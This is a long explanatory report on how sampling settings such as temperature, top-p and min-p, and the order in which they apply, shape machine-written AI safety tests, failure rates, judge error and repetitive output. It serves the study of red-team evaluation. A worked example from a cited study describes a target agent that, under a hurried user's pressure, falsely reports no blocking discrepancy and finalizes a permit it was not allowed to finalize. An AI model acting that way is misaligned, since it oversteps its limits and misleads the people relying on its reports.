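# Sampling settings when language models write safety tests

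## How a model writes safety tests, and where its sampling settings enter

Before a company releases a language model, it usually tests the model for unsafe behavior. Testers give the model questions and staged situations and count the replies that break the rules. People once wrote most of these tests by hand, but developers now often use a second language model, which can generate thousands of questions, scenarios and simulated users. Some of the second model's settings control how random each word choice is, and others determine which drafts are kept. These settings affect the tests and therefore the failure rate that the developer reports.

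In this report, the *generator* is the language model that writes the tests, and the *target model* is the model being tested. A *judge* is a model or classifier that scores a test's quality or a target model's reply. An *item* is one generated test, which can be a question, prompt or scenario. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) describes an early example, in which one model wrote questions for another and a classifier scored the replies.

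### From scores to sentences

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In an example from Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, a course on language processing, the misspelling "beeaaaach" splits into "bee", "aaa" and "ach". The longer word "undoubtedly" stays whole because the vocabulary contains it.

For any text so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all:

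p(token) = exp(score of that token) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, show how scores become probabilities for the word after "So long and thanks for", using a toy vocabulary of four words. The scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Their exponentials are about 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61. Dividing each by their sum, 7.49, gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

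The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The model computes new scores for the longer text, and the loop repeats until an end marker is drawn. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. In the same example, "the" has a probability of 0.77 once "all" is in place, so the continuation "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Each draw also affects the ones after it. If "that" is drawn, as it will be about one time in twelve, the rest of the sentence has to follow from "that".

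Sampling settings control how the next token is chosen from the model's scores. Greedy decoding always takes the top token, so it yields the same string on every run. Temperature is a number that divides the scores before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "that" falls from 0.08 to 0.02, and above 1 the probabilities of the four words move closer together. Truncation sets the probability of low-ranked tokens to zero.

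### One item's way through the pipeline

The draw is one of several places where a setting can change a test. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline for testing agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. One of their scenarios passes through every stage of the pipeline.

The generator, GPT-5.4 at temperature 0.7, receives an instruction that describes one kind of failure and includes seven complete scenarios by human experts. It drafts 100 candidate scenarios for each of sixteen kinds of failure. In one scenario about acting on misleading context, the target model plays an assistant in a building-permit office. According to a summary, a permit has passed every inspection, but the underlying records show that the fire-safety inspection still has to be repeated. The assistant may look things up and make recommendations, but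 it must not finalize the permit.

A different model, Claude Opus 4.7 at temperature 0, then scores the candidates, and a selection rule keeps 60 of each 100. Adding back the seven expert scenarios gives 67 scenarios per kind of failure and 1,072 in total.

The test is a conversation in which GPT-5.4, again at temperature 0.7, plays a user in a hurry. The target model looks up the records, which show the missing inspection. Under pressure, it then writes a summary stating that it found no blocking discrepancy, and on the third turn it moves the permit to final closeout. GPT-5.4, this time at temperature 0, judges the conversation "unsafe". The failure rate is the share of conversations that receive this verdict, and it averaged 47.1 percent across twelve target models.

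| Stage | In the permit example | Settings that act here |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Failure description and seven expert scenarios | Wording; number and choice of examples |
| Draft | 100 candidates | Choice of generator; its temperature and truncation; number of drafts |
| Filter | 60 candidates kept | Scoring model; cut-off; limits on similar items |
| Simulated user | Three increasingly impatient messages | Its model and temperature; maximum number of turns |
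| Target model's reply | Permit finalized | System prompt, temperature and truncation of the target model; replies per item |
| Verdict | "Unsafe" | Choice of judge; its temperature; threshold for "unsafe" |
| Failure rate | Share of unsafe conversations | Whether one unsafe reply among several condemns an item, or the replies are averaged |

Even a minor-looking entry in the right-hand column can change the result. When Jia and colleagues reran 180 scenarios with a limit of ten turns instead of four, the unsafe share rose from 43.3 to 49.4 percent.

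### Whose temperature?

Reports often give a temperature without making clear which model it applies to. In the permit pipeline, 0.7 is the temperature of the generator and the simulated user. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), which tests models for unsafe advice and flattery, 0.7 is the target model's temperature, and a separate table gives the judge's as 0. The generator's temperature changes which questions get asked, the target model's changes how often a given question draws an unsafe reply, and the judge's affects only the verdict on an existing reply. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use one symbol for the target model's configuration and another for the judge.

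Most pipelines use a higher sampling temperature for writing and a temperature of zero for judging. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which describes a pipeline for safety training data rather than tests, uses 0.8 to 0.9 for writing prompts and replies, so that the candidates vary. It uses 0 for judging, so that decisions to accept an item are as stable as the serving software allows.

A stable verdict can still be wrong, though. In the permit study, human annotators agreed with the judge in 78.1 percent of comparisons. (Paired annotators agreed with each other on only 80.0 percent of conversations, so much of the gap probably comes from borderline cases.) Chouldechova and colleagues show what judge error does to a failure rate when each item gets one reply:

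measured rate = (share of unsafe replies caught × true rate) + (share of safe replies wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

If a judge catches 90 percent of unsafe replies and wrongly flags 2 percent of safe ones, a target model that fails once in a thousand replies will show a failure rate of about 2.1 percent, nearly all of it due to the judge's errors. Such a judge is tolerable for measuring common failures but useless for rare ones unless a second check is run on the replies it flags.

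The reported setting may also have had no effect. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, that model ignores temperature and both common truncation settings without returning an error. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) counts 33 models that either reject a requested temperature or ignore it. A temperature in a methods table may therefore show only what the testers requested. When such a model writes the tests, the main controls left are the instruction, the choice of examples and the filter.

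### Two distributions

All the settings that decide which items reach the target model can be summed up in one object. The *item distribution* is the probability with which the whole pipeline, settings and filters included, produces each possible item. The *deployment distribution* is the probability with which each possible input occurs in real use. Write q(x) for the first, d(x) for the second, and f(x) for the failure probability of item x, the chance that one sampled reply to it is unsafe. Then, leaving judge error aside:

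rate that the test estimates = sum over all x of q(x) × f(x)

rate in real use = sum over all x of d(x) × f(x)

The target model determines f in both lines. Only the weights differ, and d does not appear in the first. A failure rate from generated items is therefore always a rate over the item distribution. The 47.1 percent in the permit study means that agents failed in nearly half of a set of scenarios written to tempt them into failing, not that they fail at half of all office work. Perez and colleagues apply the same limit to favorable results, saying that if no item draws a harmful reply, the target model is at low risk "on the distribution of tested cases".

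Even if q equaled d, a test could still miss rare failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A representative test of a thousand items will almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in a million queries, though users will encounter it thousands of times a day.

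### Finding, comparing, estimating

How much the gap between q and d matters depends on what the items are for. Some testers only want to find failures. One bad reply shows that the behavior is possible, and it hardly matters how contrived the item was. Chouldechova and colleagues call this an "existence proof." Others want to compare models, which requires the same item distribution and the same rule for counting a failure for every model, and a judge that errs equally on all of them. Estimating how often a failure will occur in real use is the most demanding goal, because the weights themselves have to be right.

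Suppose that in a real permit office, one request in a thousand comes with a summary that the records contradict. Model A wrongly finalizes the permit in 40 percent of those cases and never fails otherwise, so its true failure rate is 4 in 10,000. A generator that imitated real requests perfectly would rarely reveal these failures, because a set of 100 items would contain no contradictions about 90 percent of the time. If the tester tightens the filter until half the items contain a contradiction, 100 items yield about 20 failures.

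That is a great improvement for finding failures, but 20 percent is 500 times too high as an estimate of how often they occur. The test can also rank models wrongly. Suppose model B fails in only 20 percent of the contradictory cases but also in 0.1 percent of ordinary ones. B scores about 10 percent on the filtered test and looks twice as safe as A. In the office it fails about 12 times in 10,000 requests, three times as often as A. A tester can correct for this by weighting the results according to how common contradictions are in real use, but often nobody knows how common they are.

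Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested two ways to predict how misbehavior rates would change when OpenAI released new models. One used prompts that had caused trouble before. The other took a representative sample of past conversations and had the new model write the next reply. Among misbehaviors whose rate changed by at least half, the difficult prompts predicted the direction correctly 54 percent of the time, and the representative sample did so 92 percent of the time. The difficult prompts came from real users, so this result is about selecting prompts for difficulty, not about having a model write them. However, the representative sample underestimated the rate of one behavior by a factor of 21, and across all categories it did not significantly outperform a forecast of no change.

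Evidence suggests that sampling settings affect comparisons between models less than they do in the invented office example. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) found that model rankings mostly stayed the same under changes of settings that shifted the absolute rates.

### Clean items and unusual ones

Testers want a set of items to have high validity and high coverage. *Validity* is the share of items that are well formed and test what their designers intended. *Coverage* is how much of the range of relevant situations, including rare ones, the items test.

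Low validity directly distorts a failure rate, because a target model that helpfully answers a harmless prompt is counted as failing. Chouldechova and colleagues found requests for tips on using adult dating apps in a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts. Of the set's ten prompts on political activity, they judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, might in seven, and would not in two. The permit pipeline did much better, with 95.9 percent of human judgments rating its scenarios acceptable or better, although the researchers chose the sample by the scenarios' order after filtering, not at random.

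Sampling settings that produce cleaner test items usually produce fewer unusual ones. Jurafsky and Martin explain that each odd token is improbable, but there are so many of them that together they come up often enough to produce weird sentences. If one draw in a hundred lands on an odd token, 87 percent of 200-token items will contain at least one. Testers therefore exclude improbable tokens. But a strange yet possible situation, such as a permit whose failed inspection appears only in a handwritten note in another language, also takes improbable tokens to describe, so excluding them makes such situations rarer in the tests.

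Filters have a similar effect on whole items. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), human reviewers screened machine-written scenarios for realism and other qualities. Some of the scenarios that remained were deliberate edge cases, such as jailbreak attempts, which the paper describes as essential to the evaluation but bound to "score lower on plausibility". A stricter plausibility standard would have removed these edge cases first.

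A filter can also select for variety. The permit pipeline's filter limits how many scenarios may share a domain or theme, rather than simply keeping the 60 most polished. But it can only choose among the drafts it receives, so if none of the 100 candidates contains the handwritten note, none of the 60 it keeps will either.

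## Temperature and truncation: what happens to a rare item

Temperature and truncation change the generator's probabilities at every token, just before the random draw. Suppose a generator has written "The assistant works in a" and has four sensible ways to continue: "hospital" with a probability of 0.70, "bank" with 0.20, "school" with 0.09 and "prison" with 0.01. If the settings leave these probabilities unchanged, about ten in every thousand scenarios will take place in a prison.

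### The formulas

Temperature, written T, raises each probability to the power 1/T. Dividing by the sum then makes the results add up to one again:

new p(token) = p(token)^(1/T) / sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens

Sampling at temperature T divides the model's scores by T before the softmax, which changes the ratios between token probabilities unless T = 1. At T = 1, "hospital" is 70 times as probable as "prison". At T = 0.5, that ratio grows to 70 squared, or 4,900, and the probability of "prison" falls to about 0.019 percent, or one scenario in 5,400. At T = 1.4, the ratio shrinks to about 21, and the probability of "prison" rises to about 2.85 percent.

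Three truncation rules are common, and under each the software rescales the probabilities that remain. *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation* (Nadeem, Cho and colleagues, 2020) defines two of these rules. The third, min-p, is more recent.

- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, keeps a token if the probabilities of all tokens ranked above it add up to less than P.
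- Min-p keeps a token if its probability is at least m times that of the top token.

Top-p at 0.95 keeps "school", because "hospital" and "bank" have a combined probability of only 0.90, and removes "prison", because the three tokens above it already total 0.99. Min-p at 0.1 sets the threshold at one tenth of the top token's probability of 0.70, or 0.07, so it also keeps "school" and removes "prison". Top-k removes "prison" at any k below four.

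| Settings | Hospital | Bank | School | Prison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, no truncation | 70.0% | 20.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| T = 0.5 | 91.0% | 7.4% | 1.5% | 0.019% |
| T = 1.4 | 59.2% | 24.2% | 13.7% | 2.85% |
| T = 1, then top-p 0.95 or min-p 0.1 | 70.7% | 20.2% | 9.1% | 0 |
| T = 1.4, then top-p 0.95 or min-p 0.1 | 61.0% | 24.9% | 14.1% | 0 |

As the last row shows, both cutoffs still remove "prison" when the temperature is raised to 1.4. If temperature is applied before truncation, it has to exceed about 1.8 before "prison" passes either cutoff.

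### Which comes first

Software differs in whether it applies temperature or truncation first. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* gives an example in which three tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and top-p is 0.5. Truncation removes the third token, and temperature then affects only the choice between the other two. Hugging Face's Transformers library, a common package for running open models, applies temperature first.

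The order of temperature and truncation makes no difference for top-k, because temperature never changes the ranking. With top-p and min-p, it can determine whether a rare item can be sampled at all. For example, at T = 1.4 with a looser top-p of 0.98, software that truncates first removes the prison, because the three common settings already have a combined probability of 0.99. If the software applies temperature first, they have only about 0.97, and the prison stays with 2.85 percent. A min-p of 0.04 gives the same result. Low temperatures reverse the effect, because applying temperature first pushes the prison below cutoffs it would otherwise have cleared. A reader who finds "temperature 1.4, top-p 0.98" in a methods table therefore needs to know which software ran the generator to tell whether a prison scenario was possible.

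### Rare is not the same as impossible

Low temperature and strict truncation both make a test set look tidier, and their effects on the prison scenario are hard to tell apart in a set of a thousand items. At T = 0.5, a set of that size has only a 17 percent chance of containing a prison scenario, but a set of 100,000 items will contain about 19. With top-p at 0.95, no prison scenarios appear however many items the model generates, and later reweighting can't recover a result for an item that never appears.

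The effects multiply when an item needs several unlikely words, as strange situations often do. An item that depends on three choices, each as improbable as the prison, starts with a probability of one in a million. A temperature of 0.5 makes it about 156,000 times rarer, and 1.4 makes it about 23 times more common. Truncation blocks that exact item if it removes any of the three words.

Truncation does not necessarily block the theme, though, because it removes individual tokens, and a generator can often reach the same situation through other words. Suppose that one in ten hospital scenarios goes on to describe the patients, and that one in twenty of those descriptions makes them inmates. Then about 0.35 percent of all scenarios still take place in a prison hospital, even though the generator can no longer write "works in a prison". This happens only if truncation leaves every word of the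 alternative wording available, and a prison hospital is not quite the scenario that the tester lost. Still, a tester cannot tell from the truncation setting alone whether a theme has disappeared, and has to look for it in the finished items.

Conversely, truncation can remove a category that is fairly common as a whole because no single wording of it is common, and this is easier to miss. If the 9 percent for "school" were split evenly among thirty unusual workplaces, such as a lighthouse or an oil rig, each would have 0.3 percent. Min-p at 0.1 would remove all thirty, because it compares each word's probability separately with that of "hospital". Top-p at 0.95 would remove about half of them.

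Truncation can remove words at random instead of removing the least likely ones. Nadeem and colleagues tested a method that always keeps the top token and randomly removes each of the others, choosing again at every step. It performed about as well as the standard methods on their automatic measures of quality and diversity. Applied to the four settings with a removal rate of one half, it would leave the prison at about 0.6 percent instead of zero. They used a version of GPT-2 with 110 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the result shows only that the method is worth trying on a modern generator. The method would also let through some nonsense, which truncation is mainly meant to keep out.

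### What heat costs

Strict truncation makes a generator miss some kinds of realistic text, while high temperature leads it to produce unrealistic text. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (Pillutla, Liu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these two errors.

The four-word example omits the rest of the vocabulary, which includes tens of thousands of tokens that make no sense after "works in a". Suppose 50,000 of them share 0.1 percent of the probability equally, so each has a probability of two in a hundred million, and the four settings share the remaining 99.9 percent in the same proportions as before. Raising a probability that small to the power 1/1.4 multiplies it by about 158. The same operation multiplies the prison's 0.01 by less than 4 and the hospital's 0.70 by 1.1. After rescaling, the nonsense tokens together have about 11 percent of the probability.

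If every step of a twenty-token item carries this single-step risk, only about 10 percent of items contain no nonsense, compared with 98 percent at T = 1.

Heat makes prisons more common and clean items less common, so what matters to a tester is the share of items that are both clean and set in a prison:

| Temperature | Nonsense per token | Clean items, 20 tokens | Clean prison items, 20 tokens | Clean prison items, 200 tokens |
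|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.1% | 98% | 0.98% | 0.82% |
| 1.2 | 1.6% | 72% | 1.34% | 0.07% |
| 1.4 | 10.8% | 10% | 0.29% | practically none |

A slightly higher temperature helps when the item is a one-sentence question. Compared with 1.0, the generator writes about a third more usable prison items at 1.2, but fewer than a third as many at 1.4. For a short scenario of 200 tokens, even 1.2 does more harm than good. Prisons become more common among the clean items as the temperature rises, so a tester could in principle sample at a high temperature and discard the unusable drafts. At 1.4, this would take about ten drafts for each one kept if the drafts were 20 tokens long, and billions if they were 200.

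The exact figures depend on the invented 0.1 percent. Current generators probably give nonsensical tokens less probability than that at most steps, which reduces the damage accordingly. But a high temperature will still multiply that probability by a large factor, and it does the most harm where only one continuation makes sense, such as in the middle of a word or a name.

An experiment by Nadeem and colleagues bears on this last point. They compared two methods that adjust the temperature at every token to reach a fixed level of randomness. One method both cooled and heated, so it added randomness wherever the model had a clear favorite. The other only cooled. The first did significantly worse than ordinary sampling, and the second did about as well. In their main comparison they did not go above T = 1 at all, remarking that it "does not work well in practice". (Anthropic nevertheless used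 1.4 for some of its machine-written test sets in 2022.)

In the toy example, making a very light cut before raising the temperature keeps the text clean and still produces prisons. Min-p at 0.01 removes every token with a probability below about 0.007. "Prison" is above that threshold, and all 50,000 nonsense tokens are below it by a factor of more than 300,000. Raising the temperature to 1.4 after the cut yields 2.85 percent prisons and no nonsense. Some default settings already make a similar cut. AWS's *Request and Response*, the documentation for Claude models on Amazon's cloud, gives a default top-p of 0.999 for models that accept the setting. Applied before the temperature is raised, that would also keep "prison" and remove the nonsense here. In a real vocabulary, however, a misspelling and an unusual but valid word can have the same probability, and then no cut based on probability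 alone can keep one and remove the other.

### The dispute over min-p

Min-p became popular because of what heat does to top-p. When the example had only four words, top-p at 0.95 removed the prison even after heating to 1.4. With the nonsense tokens included, the result is quite different. After heating, the four settings together have only about 89 percent of the probability. To get to 95 percent, top-p has to keep the prison and some 27,000 nonsense tokens as well, and fewer than three in ten twenty-token items stay clean. Min-p at 0.1 asks only how each token compares with "hospital", so it removes every nonsense token. (It also removes the prison.)

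Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) introduced min-p in *Turning Up the Heat* and argued that it produces better and more varied text than top-p, especially at high temperatures. They tested it on graduate-level science questions, school arithmetic problems and creative writing. A language model and human raters judged the writing. They reported that accuracy fell less under min-p as the temperature rose, and that the human raters preferred its text.

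Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined this evidence in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that the original analysis of the human ratings had omitted data and misused statistical tests. In their own analysis, min-p did not beat the alternatives on quality, diversity or the trade-off between them. The original team then ran a new human study with a different task and scoring scheme, and the critics read its results as further evidence against an advantage for min-p.

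They also reran the benchmarks over a wide range of settings. A method tried at more settings has more chances of a lucky high score. When they tried each method at the same number of settings, min-p's lead disappeared.

The critics have the stronger argument about overall performance. This sort of comparison requires an equal number of attempts, and the result fits an older finding by Nadeem and colleagues. They found that top-k, top-p and temperature all traded quality against diversity, and gave similar quality when tuned to the same diversity. In that study, 602 crowdworkers rated machine-written news sentences. Adding a temperature of 0.8 to a loose top-k of 500 gave about the same result as a top-k of 30 alone.

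The arithmetic above still holds. If a tester applies a high temperature before truncating, top-p can let in thousands of tokens that min-p would exclude. But a tester who tunes top-p properly would avoid this by choosing a lower temperature or a stricter cutoff. The dispute is also only partly relevant to rare items, because benchmark accuracy and story ratings don't measure how often a sensible but unlikely setting survives, and both methods remove the prison at common values. The strictness of the cutoff and whether it comes before or after temperature probably matter more than which rule a tester picks.

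### Cooling tokens is not cooling items

A temperature of 0.5 does not always make an improbable item rarer or a probable item more common. It would if the software applied the temperature once to whole items, by squaring the probability of each complete text and rescaling over all possible texts. But samplers reshape the probabilities one token at a time, as Pillutla and colleagues set out. The result differs because the rescaling at each step does not account for how many different texts could follow.

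The difference can even reverse the effect. Suppose that the generator can produce 100 equally likely stories for each of the hospital, the bank and the school, but only one for the prison. Each hospital story then has a probability of 0.7 percent and the prison story has 1 percent, so the prison story is the most probable item even though the prison is the rarest setting.

| | Prison at T = 0.5 | Prison at T = 1 | Prison at T = 1.4 |
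|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature applied per token | 0.019% | 1% | 2.85% |
| Temperature applied to whole items | 1.8% | 1% | 0.8% |

Lowering the temperature over whole items would make the prison story more common, and raising it would make the story less common. Ordinary token-by-token temperature has the opposite effect, because when the model chooses the story's setting, the temperature acts only on the 1 percent probability of that choice. A tester who raises the temperature to get more unusual items may therefore get mainly more unusual words, including rare words that lead into a stock story.

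Applying temperature exactly to whole items is impractical because it requires a sum over every text the generator could write. A tester can still calculate an item's probability under the settings used by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens after temperature and truncation. The software has to record these probabilities rather than the model's original ones.

### When temperature changes little

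Temperature hardly matters in some uses, unlike in the examples so far. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, had language models answer a European survey about artificial intelligence in place of real people. Each model received profiles of actual respondents, including age, job and country, and answered every question with a number from 1 to 4. The researchers averaged the answers into three scores, each based on five or eight questions and about 10,900 to 12,600 respondents.

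Three of the models, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, generated the complete sample at temperatures of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. Average scores differed from those at 0.5 by at most about 0.02 points on the four-point scale. The spread of the scores barely changed either. On general attitudes, for instance, GPT-4.1 mini's standard deviation rose from 0.491 at 0.2 to 0.514 at 1.0, which closed only about a quarter of the gap to the real respondents' standard deviation of about 0.58.

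The choice of model mattered far more than temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced about half the real spread on that score, while Grok produced a third more than the real spread. The researchers caution that providers may implement temperature on different scales, so 0.5 may not give the same amount of randomness in every model. But this cannot explain why each model changed so little when its own temperature went up.

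Individual answers were less stable than the totals. When the researchers matched each simulated respondent across temperatures, the correlations with the T = 0.5 scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.97. Much of the individual variation must have canceled out over thousands of respondents.

This is good evidence that temperature can be unimportant for averages, but weak evidence about rare test items. The models could give only four valid answers to each question, the temperature never went above 1, and the different profiles probably supplied most of the variety. A scenario generator writes hundreds of free tokens and can go wrong in far more ways. A stable mean and standard deviation also don't rule out large changes at the extremes. In the workplace example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the number of scenarios set in a prison by a factor of more than fifty, while the share set in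 a hospital would rise only from 70 to 91 percent.

Temperature also seems to have a limited effect on judging. In *Two Truths and A Lie*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 look for defects in 13 engineering requirements, 100 times at each of five temperatures from 0 to 1. The model's pattern of errors changed only modestly, and not steadily in one direction.

### Who can still set the temperature

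Developers no longer choose a temperature for many of the strongest commercial models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, they should leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and some values cause the request to fail with an error. Requests to the small, cheap Claude Haiku 5.5 can fail in the same way, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts the settings, but text written with non-default values may lack Anthropic's watermark, which matters to anyone who tracks the origin of test data.

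OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells users to remove temperature and top-p from any request that has reasoning on, meaning the hidden working a model does before it answers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot run with reasoning off, so their users cannot change either setting. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run without it, so their testers must choose between a generator that reasons about its scenario and one whose temperature they can set. The policy goes back at least to GPT-5, whose users reported in the forum thread *GPT-5 models* that the software rejected any temperature other than the default of 1.

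Google's approach is riskier for testers because nothing visibly fails. Citing Google's migration guide, Schmalbach reports in *Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite Ignore Temperature* that both models ignore all three settings. EvoLink, which resells access to models, quotes Google as planning to return an error instead "in future model generations". Until then, a tester could run the same generator at temperatures of 0.5 and 1.4, find no difference and conclude that temperature does not matter.

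Something similar may have happened in the building-permit study, which lists a temperature of 0 for Claude Opus 4.7, the model that scored the candidate scenarios. Shefa and colleagues, who ran Claude Opus 4.7 with its default settings, report that it does not support temperature tuning. This would not invalidate the permit study's scores, but repeating the scoring might select a somewhat different set of scenarios.

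Even when the maker locks a generator's sampling settings, it may still truncate the probabilities, and an outside tester cannot directly find out where the cut lies. Testers who need to know whether a prison scenario was rare or impossible can use an older commercial model or run an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, on their own machines. Running the model themselves lets them choose the temperature, the cut and the order in which the two are applied, and record the probability of every token. The generator is usually weaker, however.

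## Why models repeat themselves even when sampling is loose

Sampling at a temperature of 1 without truncation leaves a generator's probabilities unchanged, so its items can be only as varied as those probabilities allow. In the workplace example, "prison" had an invented probability of 1 percent. Real generators often give valid but less obvious choices a much lower probability. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, asked GPT-5.5 to name a random city in the world, and most of its answers were Valparaíso, Chile. Researchers call it *mode collapse* when a model concentrates on a few typical outputs although many others would be valid.

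### Ten answers, two or three ideas

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) measures how many different answers a model gives to the same prompt in ten tries at a temperature of 1. The researchers wrote 100 prompts, such as "Tell me a riddle", and took 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. Two answers counted as different only if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story with the same plot but new names did not count as different. A small classifier trained on 1,000 human-labeled pairs made this judgment. The paper gives the classifier's agreement with human labels as 79 percent in one place and 71 percent in another, so the counts are approximate.

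| Model | Different answers out of ten |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 3.03 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 5.66 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 3.20 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 5.24 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 6.74 |

Eight of the researchers also answered the 100 handwritten prompts, and their answers were more varied than those of most models. When asked for the best car to get in 2023, each of them named a different car. All five GPT-4o answers printed in the paper recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid.

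Larger models in a family often produced less varied output than smaller ones, but a tester can't fix the repetition by picking the smallest model. The model with the most varied output in the table scored lower than GPT-4o on a combined measure of novelty and quality.

### The same ideas from different companies

Mixing generators may add little variety, because different models tend to give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 70 models, 25 of them in detail. Each model answered 100 open-ended user queries 50 times, at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9. The researchers converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, to measure how similar the answers were. Answers to unrelated queries had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. Among one model's answers to the same query, the average similarity was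 above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

Jiang and colleagues wrongly describe these settings as "maximally aggressive sampling". A top-p of 0.9 would remove both the school and the prison from the workplace example. Their second run was much looser, with a temperature of 2.0 and a min-p of 0.1. Even the prison would pass that cutoff if the software applied temperature before min-p. Still, 61.2 percent of answer pairs in that run had a similarity above 0.8.

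Two answers to the same prompt can have a similarity above 0.8 even when their ideas clearly differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared such answers, for example one that described time as a river and one that described it as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess repetition remains, but much of the high similarity comes from answering the same question.

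Labels are easier to interpret than similarity scores. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had Claude Fable 5 record what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the 750 answers, a sculptor in 18.4 percent and a pickpocket in 16.4 percent (some answers offered several metaphors). Another 23 comparisons appeared fewer than seven times each. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters in the original study, a river and a weaver, but the river accounted for 90.2 percent of that study's answers and the weaver for only 3.3 percent.

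A generator with one dominant idea and many rare ones is better for a tester than one with only two ideas, because the rare ones can still turn up. However, they seldom do in the usual format, where an answer offers a single metaphor. In those answers, 26 of the 37 comparisons never appeared, and the river's share rose to 85.1 percent.

Neither study compared the models with a matched group of people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but gave up because they suspected language models had written most of the answers. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so a faithful imitation of human writing might use it often too.

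### Validity and diversity as two numbers

These studies measured finished answers. Banayeeanzade and colleagues looked for the cause in the next-token probabilities, starting from two definitions:

validity = sum of p(y) over all valid outputs y

diversity = e^H / number of valid outputs

Here p(y) is the probability of a complete output. H is the entropy, −Σ p ln p, of the valid outputs after their probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, and e^H is an effective number of choices. The four workplaces, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, have an entropy of 0.83, so they offer as much variety as 2.3 equally likely workplaces. Dividing 2.3 by the number of workplaces gives a diversity of 0.58. Lowering the temperature to T = 0.5 reduces the effective number to 1.4.

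The definition treats all valid outputs as equally desirable, which suits a request for random digits. But a safety test meant to imitate real use should contain common situations more often than rare ones, so its ideal diversity is below 1.

The study attributes low diversity to two faults in next-token probabilities, and the 14 models it covered generally had both. The first is poor *order calibration*, which means that some invalid tokens are more probable than some valid ones. The second is poor *shape calibration*, which means that a token's probability is not proportional to the number of valid outputs it can lead to.

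### Darth Vader at rank 35,007

To test the order, the researchers needed to know which tokens were valid. They stopped a model partway through an answer, forced it to continue with a particular token, and let it finish by always taking the most likely token. A judge, Qwen3.5-35B, then scored the result from 1 to 10 on grammar, sense and overall quality. The forced token counted as valid if all three scores were at least 9.

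In one example, the story so far was just the word "In". The top-ranked next token led to "In 2045, the last library was a single glass pod", which scored 10. Lower-ranked tokens led to "Ineeded to write a story" (rank 208, score 7), "Inebriated by the scent of rain on hot asphalt" (rank 507, score 10), "In gone, the clock struck thirteen" (rank 23,606, score 7) and "In Darth Vader's castle" (rank 35,007, score 10). Any cutoff that keeps the Darth Vader opening also keeps "In gone", because "In gone" ranks higher.

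The researchers repeated this for up to three consecutive tokens, sampling 100 of the top 1,000 candidates at each position. For every possible cutoff, they computed precision (the share of kept tokens that are valid) and recall (the share of valid continuations that remain reachable). Even the best cutoff involved a trade-off between the two, which got worse from the first position to the third. Larger models did slightly better overall, but with precision fixed at 0.8, recall stayed low and did not rise steadily with model size.

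Some of this disorder may come from the judge. Its verdicts matched human labels in 80.9 percent of 100 cases, and a judge with that error rate would make even a perfectly ordered list look mixed. Better evidence for the ordering fault comes from a task that needs no judge, in which models wrote random numbers whose sum was limited. Even when the cutoff was set to the exact number of valid tokens at each step, the output could not be both fully valid and fully diverse.

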